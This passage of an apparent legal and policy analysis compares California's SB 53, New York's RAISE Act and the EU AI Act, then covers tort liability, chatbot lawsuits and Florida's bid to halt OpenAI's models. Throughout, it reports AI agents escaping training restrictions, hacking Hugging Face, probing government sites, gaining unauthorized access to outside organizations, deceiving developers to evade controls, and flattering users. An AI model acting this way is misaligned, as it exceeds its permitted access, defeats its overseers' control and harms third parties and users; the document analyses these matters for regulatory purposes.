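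New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a San Francisco company has to comply if New Yorkers use its chatbot.

The European rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these requirements, and companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft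 signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

The table compares the three laws. The New York penalties come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the American reporting deadlines come from an article by the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which developers it covers | Those that train models with more than 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | The same | Those that sell models trained with more than 10^25 operations in the EU; no revenue test |
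| What they must publish | A safety framework, reviewed yearly, and a report on each new model | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Summaries of the framework and of model reports where these help reduce risk; the AI Office gets fuller versions |
| How fast they must report incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
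| Protection for employees who report dangers | Special protection for staff who work on severe risks | None in the Act; general state labor law applies | The EU's general whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general and financial regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office |
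| When it took effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; enforcement began a year later |

SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrower than it looks. According to a California Assembly analysis, one of the changes that softened the bill limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Developers must report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So a developer might not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's servers but hurts nobody.

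The state also keeps secret much of what it receives. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, these assessments and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish anonymous, combined figures on incidents each year. Secrecy probably makes companies more candid, but it prevents outsiders from comparing the private assessments with the public ones.

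### Employees who report dangers

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for reporting. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

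The protection does not cover reports to journalists. It also does not cover an engineer in another department who happens to see an alarming result. California's general whistleblower law covers that engineer if she reports a suspected violation of law, but releasing a dangerous model is often legal, so she might have no violation to report. New York's general law is broader because it also protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it is legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco.

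Large developers in California must also give their risk staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company must update the person who made a report every month, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. A warning could therefore reach the directors even if the chief executive withheld it, though it might arrive up to three months late, when customers are already using the model. Once the directors had received the warning, they could not easily tell a court that they had not known about the risk.

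Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and that the AI Office has opened a tool for receiving tips. A researcher in San Francisco could send evidence to Brussels through that tool, but if her employer fired her for it, she would find it much harder to get her job back under European law.

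### Whether any of them forbids a dangerous release

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments replaced the ban with duties modeled on those in California's law.

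Hochul's objection had merit, because there is no agreed method for deciding how much catastrophic risk is reasonable. But even a vague ban would have made compliance depend on whether the model was too dangerous, while under the final law it depends on whether the company did what it said it would do. Davis Polk, another law firm, says the main duty is to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, and California's SB 53 has the same structure. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that for companies under SB 53, "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

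If a chief executive releases a model despite written warnings from safety staff, the result under SB 53 depends mainly on the framework:

- If the framework says the company will not release a model above a certain risk level, and the model is above it, the release is a violation.
- If the framework says only that senior managers will weigh the evidence, and they did, the release is lawful.
- If the public report on the model describes the risk as low and leaves out the warning, the company may have made a misleading statement. The statute excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a real disagreement among the staff would help the company.

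Like disclosure law, SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. It limits this problem by requiring every framework to cover certain subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators, but it does not specify how strict the thresholds must be.

European law gives the safety staff's warning more weight. A developer that knew of a severe risk and did little about it may have broken its duty to reduce the risk, regardless of what its framework required. Companies that signed the code have also promised to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office can examine the model, demand better safeguards and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw it.

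That comes closest to a legal prohibition, but it works after the fact, and the AI Office gets most of its information from the companies. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

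### Weakening a framework before a release

If a company's nearly finished model would fail the company's framework, the company can change the framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could apparently relax a threshold on March 1, release the model on March 2 and publish the change and justification on March 31. A court might decide that the old version still bound the company until it published the new one, but no court has considered the question. A false justification could lead to a penalty under SB 53 as well as a claim for deception.

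A company could satisfy the rule by saying that its rivals are about to launch. The rule would still have some effect, because the company has to give its reasons publicly, and competitors, journalists and employees can challenge those reasons.

The European code gives a company five business days to send the AI Office its updated framework. The office can find that the new version doesn't reduce systemic risk enough. Neither American law provides for such a finding. A company's duties under the Act stay the same when it rewrites its framework.

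Some companies have separated the promises they make to the public from the ones the law enforces. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and a second "frontier compliance framework". OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to meet regulatory requirements. If only the second document counts under SB 53, a company can weaken the better-known first one without the statute applying to the change.

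### Fines and revenue

Anthropic's $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 gives a sense of how small the American fines are:

- **One day of revenue:** $16.8 billion ÷ 92 days ≈ $183 million.
- **The maximum fine under SB 53:** $1 million ÷ $183 million ≈ 0.55% of a day's revenue, or about 8 minutes.
- **The maximum for a repeat violation in New York:** $3 million, or about 24 minutes.
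- **The European maximum:** 3% of a year's revenue, or about 11 days (0.03 × 365). At the third-quarter rate, this would be roughly $2 billion.

The European fine would be smaller in practice for a company growing this fast, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's revenue, but it would still be hundreds of times the size of the American fines.

The American penalties were originally higher. California's bill once allowed fines of $10 million, and New York's law allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even $30 million is about four hours of Anthropic's revenue. A developer could commit several violations with one model, and SB 53 does not specify how to count them. But 80 fines at the maximum would still total less than half a day of Anthropic's revenue.

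If a board skipped tests its framework required to avoid a delay costing $5 billion, it would save 5,000 times the maximum fine of $1 million, so the fine is unlikely to deter it. The directors' duty of loyalty might, because it forbids them from knowingly breaking the law for profit, however small the penalty. A violation could also cost the company far more than $1 million through publicity and by giving other plaintiffs evidence.

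### Complaints under SB 53

The best-known complaint concerns OpenAI. Its Frontier Governance Framework says that it will assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assign each risk a tier from one to three. In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

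OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had tested the two later models under its Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. But the Midas Project points out that the framework does not assess loss of control, the danger OpenAI's agents had demonstrated in July.

The complaint looks fairly strong if OpenAI made no such assessment, since the statute requires a company to follow its framework. It is weaker if OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, because the dispute would then be about what the company had to publish. Either way, three maximum fines would total $3 million, and only Attorney General Bonta, not the Midas Project, can sue for them.

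California Attorney General Bonta is not known to have sought any penalty under SB 53. In September, his office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. Yet his November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relied on unfair competition and nuisance law rather than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which seems like the kind of claim SB 53 was designed for.

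SB 53 may have been a poor fit for the California attorney general's case against OpenAI. The law lets him ask for a penalty but does not mention court orders. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that his suit asks a judge to order OpenAI to stop its risky activities. OpenAI may also have had no duty to report the attack under SB 53, because nobody is known to have been physically hurt in it.

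### Europe's first test case

The EU's AI Office moved faster, gaining its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sending its first formal requests for information on August 24. More than 30 developers received them, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis.

In October, the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face attack and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were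 becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Commission may not have the power to punish either company for these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for such work. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An anonymous Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports both views, citing Euronews.

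Scannell's reading of the text is better, at least for a model the company never sells. The virus comparison supports having a law about escapes, but it does not show that the AI Act covers them. The Commission would have a stronger case if a company later sold the same model in Europe, because it could then ask whether the company's risk assessment had properly addressed the escape. It could also ask whether the safeguards for models already on sale have the same weaknesses.

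OpenAI did not rely on the exemption at first. It filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). A company can report voluntarily and still contest a fine, so the filing is weak evidence of how OpenAI would defend itself.

The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies, and it had announced no finding against either company by early December.

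If Scannell is right, a developer could largely avoid the European rules by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use, even though that model could still escape. SB 53 handles this somewhat better because its frameworks must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and the state receives the confidential summaries.

Illinois goes further with its 2026 law, SB 315, which regulates development as well as deployment and requires yearly outside audits, according to Huxiu. An auditor could find a leak in a company's test environment before an AI agent finds it. However, the law's main disclosure duties begin when a company deploys a model.

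### Congress and the state laws

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

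The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would override some state AI laws but would let the federal government stop the deployment of risky models. Senators were negotiating a separate bill. Neither had passed by mid-November, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe much like those SB 53 describes, with the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress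 a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

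In the case of the release despite warnings, the department would need to learn of the staff's memo, show that the danger was imminent and not just serious, and persuade a judge with no special knowledge of AI while the company's own experts testified that the safeguards worked. None of the incidents reported in the summer of 2026 appears to have come near the draft's thresholds for harm. A model that kept escaping and hacking websites might not meet them until it did something much worse.

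Critics also attacked the draft's system of outside evaluators. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators would not need a license. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but those that did not look carefully would rarely find one. The draft gives the department no power to respond by setting stricter standards.

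Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June. Its case for involving a judge is stronger than the critics acknowledge, because an official who can block a model without proof can also use that power to punish a company he dislikes. The administration had imposed sweeping export controls on Anthropic that summer. Hashim also praises the draft's provisions on company security and its ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research, which he considers improvements on the FRONTIER Act.

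The more serious objection to Anthropic's draft is that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Both bills would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, but only Anthropic's would also take away this power. Calvin thinks this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. That depends on whether a state court would ever have blocked one, which the nonprofits suing in San Francisco are trying to find out. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

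## Liability for harm and court orders to stop

The American safety statutes let a developer decide how careful to be and then hold it to that decision. But if a model hurts someone, a jury applying tort law, the law of injuries, can find the developer's precautions inadequate even if the developer followed its own safety framework exactly.

The threat of damages gives developers a good reason to prevent ordinary harms, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide, because the family can sue and the company can afford to pay. The threat is much weaker for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Several states and nonprofits have asked courts to stop risky development before it causes harm, but no such order had become public by early December 2026.

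### The ordinary duty of care

A company owes an ordinary duty of care to anyone it could foreseeably injure, including users and bystanders. It must take reasonable precautions, but unlike a fiduciary it does not have to put those people's interests ahead of its own. This duty also differs from the duty of care that directors owe. Courts rarely judge whether directors made good decisions, but a jury in an injury case does judge whether the company acted reasonably.

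Even if board minutes would protect directors from a stockholder's lawsuit, the company could still lose a bystander's lawsuit if the jury thought a reasonable developer would have waited. Exculpation clauses would not help either, because they do not apply to claims by outsiders.

Plaintiffs suing AI developers mostly rely on four kinds of claim:

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | What a court can order |
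| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | The company owed her a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her injury | Damages |
| Product liability | The product had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning, and this caused her injury; she usually need not prove carelessness | Damages |
| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with a right the whole public shares, such as public health; a private plaintiff also needs a special injury of her own | An order to end the nuisance, sometimes with money to repair the damage |
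| California's Unfair Competition Law | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent; a private plaintiff must also have lost money or property | An injunction and the return of money; public officials can also win penalties |

Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Skipping a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss the accident would cause.

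Suppose a three-month delay costs $5 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion accident by one percentage point. The delay prevents an expected loss of $10 billion (0.01 × $1 trillion), which is more than it costs, so releasing the model immediately would be negligent. If the delay lowers the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it prevents an expected loss of $1 billion, and immediate release would be reasonable. Nobody can estimate these probabilities this precisely, and jurors seldom do the calculation. But a court applying negligence law can find that a company should have accepted a very expensive delay, whereas the fiduciary duties of an ordinary company's directors almost never require one.

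A developer also cannot defend a release just by showing that its rivals would have done the same. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about on a working radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

The same reasoning limits what a company gains by weakening its safety framework. The company withdraws a promise but must still take reasonable care. An injured person could show the jury the old version as evidence that the company knew of a practical safeguard and dropped it.

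Causation is often the hardest thing for an injured bystander to prove. She may be unable to show which model a criminal used, or that he would have failed without it. The criminal's deliberate act may also break the legal connection between the company's carelessness and her injury, unless the crime was foreseeable. Since January 2026, California has barred developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously.

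### Written warnings from safety staff

If a chief executive releases a model despite written warnings, an injured person can use the warnings in a tort suit to prove that the company foresaw the danger. This is true even if the board's response to the warnings would protect the directors from stockholders under corporate law. If the company released the model without a good answer to the warnings, the injured person may also be able to prove gross negligence (a conscious disregard for other people's safety), which can lead to punitive damages.

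Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges in his office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and Altman that OpenAI ignored its own scientists and that Altman personally pushed through the release of the 2024 model GPT-4o without enough safety review. Uthmeier wants to hold Altman personally liable, which the law allows if an executive took part in the wrong himself. Altman has defended releasing models in stages as a way to learn about safety "while the stakes are relatively low", but Uthmeier replies that people have already died.

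Liability for harm gives officers a more direct reason to heed warnings than the duty of oversight does, because a plaintiff can sue without the board's permission. It also gives a company's lawyers a reason to discourage staff from putting warnings in writing. California's anonymous reporting channel for risk staff makes that harder, though managers can still ask staff to raise warnings by phone instead.

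Tort law puts almost no pressure on AI companies to release models sooner. A patient who might have benefited from an unreleased model cannot sue its developer for delaying it.

### Proposals to make developers their users' fiduciaries

Some scholars want companies to owe their users more than reasonable care. Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, argued in 2016 that online companies should be "information fiduciaries", with duties like those doctors and lawyers owe to people who confide in them. Others have applied the idea to AI assistants.

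Such a duty would address a common complaint about chatbots, that they flatter their users. OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". A fiduciary could not flatter a lonely user to keep him talking, because that would serve the company at his expense.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors of Delaware companies already owe their loyalty to stockholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. That conflict is real, but it would not prevent a legislature from requiring loyalty to users. Directors may not break the law for profit, so stockholders could not complain that the company obeyed such a requirement.

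The proposal's larger weakness, from a safety point of view, is that it protects users, who are not the main potential victims of a biological attack or an escaped agent. Developers also should not be loyal to a user who is planning an attack.

### What the chatbot cases have decided

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had spent months talking to an AI character on the company's app. She also sued the app's founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology.

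In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that its output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

Her ruling on products was important because courts had been reluctant to apply product liability to information. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, holding that product liability covered the physical book but not the advice in it. A developer could compare a chatbot's bad medical advice to that book, but the comparison works less well for features that encourage a child to keep talking all night. In the European Union, a 2024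 directive requires member countries to treat software, including AI, as a product from December 9, 2026.

Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges are free to reject.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair business practices. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to sources of help. No verdict had become public by early December 2026.

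OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Some concern violence against people who never used the chatbot. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes one over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a victim's widow has replied that the company cannot use the First Amendment as a defense.

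These bystander cases matter more for catastrophic risk than the suicide cases do. If a court holds that a developer must protect strangers from a user it has reason to think is dangerous, the same rule could apply to a user asking about pathogens. California imposed a similar duty on psychotherapists in *Tarasoff* (1976), after a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and then did so. But a rule based on what a company knows could discourage developers from scanning conversations for threats, because learning of more threats would give them more duties. Courts could avoid this by basing the duty on what a careful developer would have known.

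The lawsuits seem to have changed products already. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Character Technologies barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025. Legislators and regulators were also pressing both companies at the time, so the lawsuits were not the only cause. Neither company is publicly known to have delayed a more capable model because of the lawsuits.

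### Disasters larger than the company

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company is worth *E*, and its model has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*. The expected harm to society is *p* × *H*. But if *H* is greater than *E*, the company cannot pay the difference, and its stockholders do not have to, so the most it can expect to lose in damages is *p* × the smaller of *H* and *E*. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

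OpenAI was valued at over $850 billion when Florida sued, and Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion at its stock offering, so $1 trillion is a reasonable round number for a leading developer's valuation. The table is based on the assumption that a delay would lower the chance of an accident by 0.2 percentage points.

| Cost of the accident | Expected saving to society | Expected saving to a $1 trillion company | Expected saving to a $50 billion company |
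| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $1 trillion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $100 million |
| $10 trillion | $20 billion | $2 billion | $100 million |

If the delay costs $5 billion, then in the last row it is worth $20 billion to society but only $2 billion to the larger company. A company that cared only about money would release the model without waiting. That release would be negligent under Hand's formula, but a judgment after an accident would leave at least $9 trillion of harm uncompensated. The smaller company would have even less reason to wait, which is worrying if cheaper methods let small companies build dangerous models.

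The company's expected loss would be lower still, because some victims could not trace their injuries to the model or would die before they could sue. Executives also have motives besides avoiding damages, since they could lose their reputations, go to prison or die in the same disaster. The calculation shows that the threat of damages adds little to those motives when the potential harm is greatest.

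A much smaller disaster can bankrupt a company. The California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing as much as $30 billion in claims over wildfires. It later settled with fire victims for $13.5 billion, half of it in its own stock.

One proposed remedy is to make developers buy insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge careless developers more. The United States already requires nuclear plant owners to carry liability insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these would provide about $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount.

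Insurance could not cover a $10 trillion disaster either. The world's reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, together had a little over $700 billion of capital in 2025. Insurers also base their prices on past losses, and no AI catastrophe has happened yet. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Compulsory insurance would not make an AI company pay for the whole risk, but it could still improve safety practices, because an insurer with $20 billion at stake would want to see the company's test results.

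Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts instead impose heavy punitive damages on a developer for a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it still had money.

The punitive damages would have to be very large. Suppose that 1,000 small accidents happen for every catastrophe of the same kind, and that the catastrophe would leave $9 trillion in damages unpaid. Each small accident should then carry $9 billion in punitive damages ($9 trillion ÷ 1,000). If the accident caused $10 million in actual damages, the punitive award would be 900 times that amount. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of actual damages would be constitutional. That would limit the award to about $90 million, or 1% of what the calculation requires.

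In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. A jury would presumably have even less freedom to punish a company for injuries it might have caused but didn't. The figure of 1,000 would also be a guess, and opposing expert witnesses could put it at 10 or 10 million. Weil's idea is sound economics, but legislators would probably have to turn it into a fine or a tax on risky models before it could work at the necessary scale.

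### Florida's request to halt new models

A court order to stop does not depend on how much a company can pay, so it is the most obvious remedy when the risk is of harm too large for the company to pay for. Uthmeier asked for such an order in September 2026.

He had sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1. Four of his ten claims rely on Florida's consumer-protection statute, and the rest include negligence, gross negligence, product liability and public nuisance. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, state prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading the university gunman's conversations with ChatGPT.

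The consumer statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Uthmeier alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million, or 200 times the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53. Because the consumer statute applies to each consumer, it can lead to much larger penalties than SB 53, even though only SB 53 was written with AI in mind.

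The two sides spent the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. In July it was before a federal judge, Aileen Cannon, and Florida was asking to return to state court, according to Breckenridge (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*. Uthmeier had expressly given up any federal claim in the complaint to keep the case in state court. A judge sent it back there in September, according to Dickerson (2026) in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

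On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the lawsuit continued. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also wants to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from using human-like language or prolonging conversations.

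Uthmeier argues in his motion that the defendants have already endorsed the injunction, partly because Altman had publicly called for AI development to slow down: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This argument is clever but not quite fair, because a company can want a rule that slows everyone down without wanting an order that stops it alone. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted policies for the whole industry (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

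Florida courts normally grant a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff will probably win, money could not repair the harm, and the order would serve the public interest. Uthmeier's evidence for the halt includes several incidents in which OpenAI's agents got past their restrictions and gained or attempted access to outside computer systems. He also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behavior. Walker and Lotz note that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

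The request to protect children is more likely to be granted than the request to halt new models. The original complaint concerns how ChatGPT treats Floridians, but OpenAI trains its models outside Florida, and a model that escaped could affect people anywhere. A judge may doubt that a dispute about chatbots and teenagers justifies court control over the company's research.

A Florida appeals court was also skeptical of a similar request in 2001. Miami-Dade County had sued gun makers, partly for creating a public nuisance, and wanted a judge to order them to redesign their guns. The court viewed this as an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts and upheld the dismissal of the case. Uthmeier's position is stronger in one respect, because OpenAI still controls its models after people start using them, whereas gun makers lose control of their guns when they sell them.

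No ruling on the motion had become public by early December 2026.

### Whether the motion caused OpenAI's pause

OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in the same week of September, so it is tempting to credit Florida. The dates rule that out:

- **September 20:** A model in training got past OpenAI's restrictions on internet access, and the company stopped that training run.
- **Friday, September 25:** OpenAI announced a wider pause, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites.
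- **Saturday, September 26:** Axios published its report on the tens of thousands of incidents.
- **Monday, September 28:** Uthmeier filed his motion, which cites the Axios report.

The date of the pause comes from *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press story published two days before the motion. Pusateri's reply to the motion confirms that the pause came first: "On Friday, we announced we've paused training our most capable models" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*).

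The motion therefore could not have caused the pause unless OpenAI knew it was coming, and nothing public suggests that. Uthmeier's June lawsuit and California's investigation of the company are more plausible influences, but OpenAI gave a different reason. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that when OpenAI argued that its training was safe, it had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The incident on September 20 exposed a gap in those controls.

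OpenAI had also paused in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and the safeguards that followed increased the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%. No court or regulator had ordered the pause or the safeguards.

Anthropic's behavior supports the view that the incidents themselves were the main cause. It paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), even though Florida had not sued it.

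Liability may still have contributed to OpenAI's decision to stop and fix the problem, though there is no public evidence that it did. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could hardly have called another escape unforeseeable, and a jury would have been far less forgiving of a second accident than of the first.

On the day Florida filed its motion, OpenAI said it had scrapped the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing. Wheatley reports both events but does not connect them, and the motion is unlikely to have led OpenAI to abandon a flagship model within hours. OpenAI chose the cautious option, at what must have been considerable cost, after the kind of warning that Uthmeier accuses it of ignoring in 2024.

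The pause may even have made the injunction harder to get. OpenAI can argue that a judge need not forbid what it has already stopped doing. But courts are wary of that defense when the defendant is free to start again, and OpenAI had said it would resume training once it was confident in its safeguards. The injunction would have let someone outside the company decide when the safeguards were good enough.

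### The eight states

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, endangering children and misleading consumers about its safety. The states want penalties, damages and changes to the chatbot. OpenAI replied that it already had parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

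Some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. If a judge took this condition literally, the restriction could last for years, because researchers have no agreed way to demonstrate alignment.

A judge is unlikely to grant that request in a consumer-protection case, but the states may not need a court order. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the lawsuits followed Meta's agreement to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. Forty-two attorneys general had joined the litigation against Meta in 2023, compared with eight states suing OpenAI so far. If more states join and the potential payout grows, OpenAI might agree in a settlement to limits on its research that no court would have imposed. Delaware and California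 obtained their 2025 safety terms from OpenAI in much the same way, by threatening an outcome the company could not accept.

### The attempt to halt five developers

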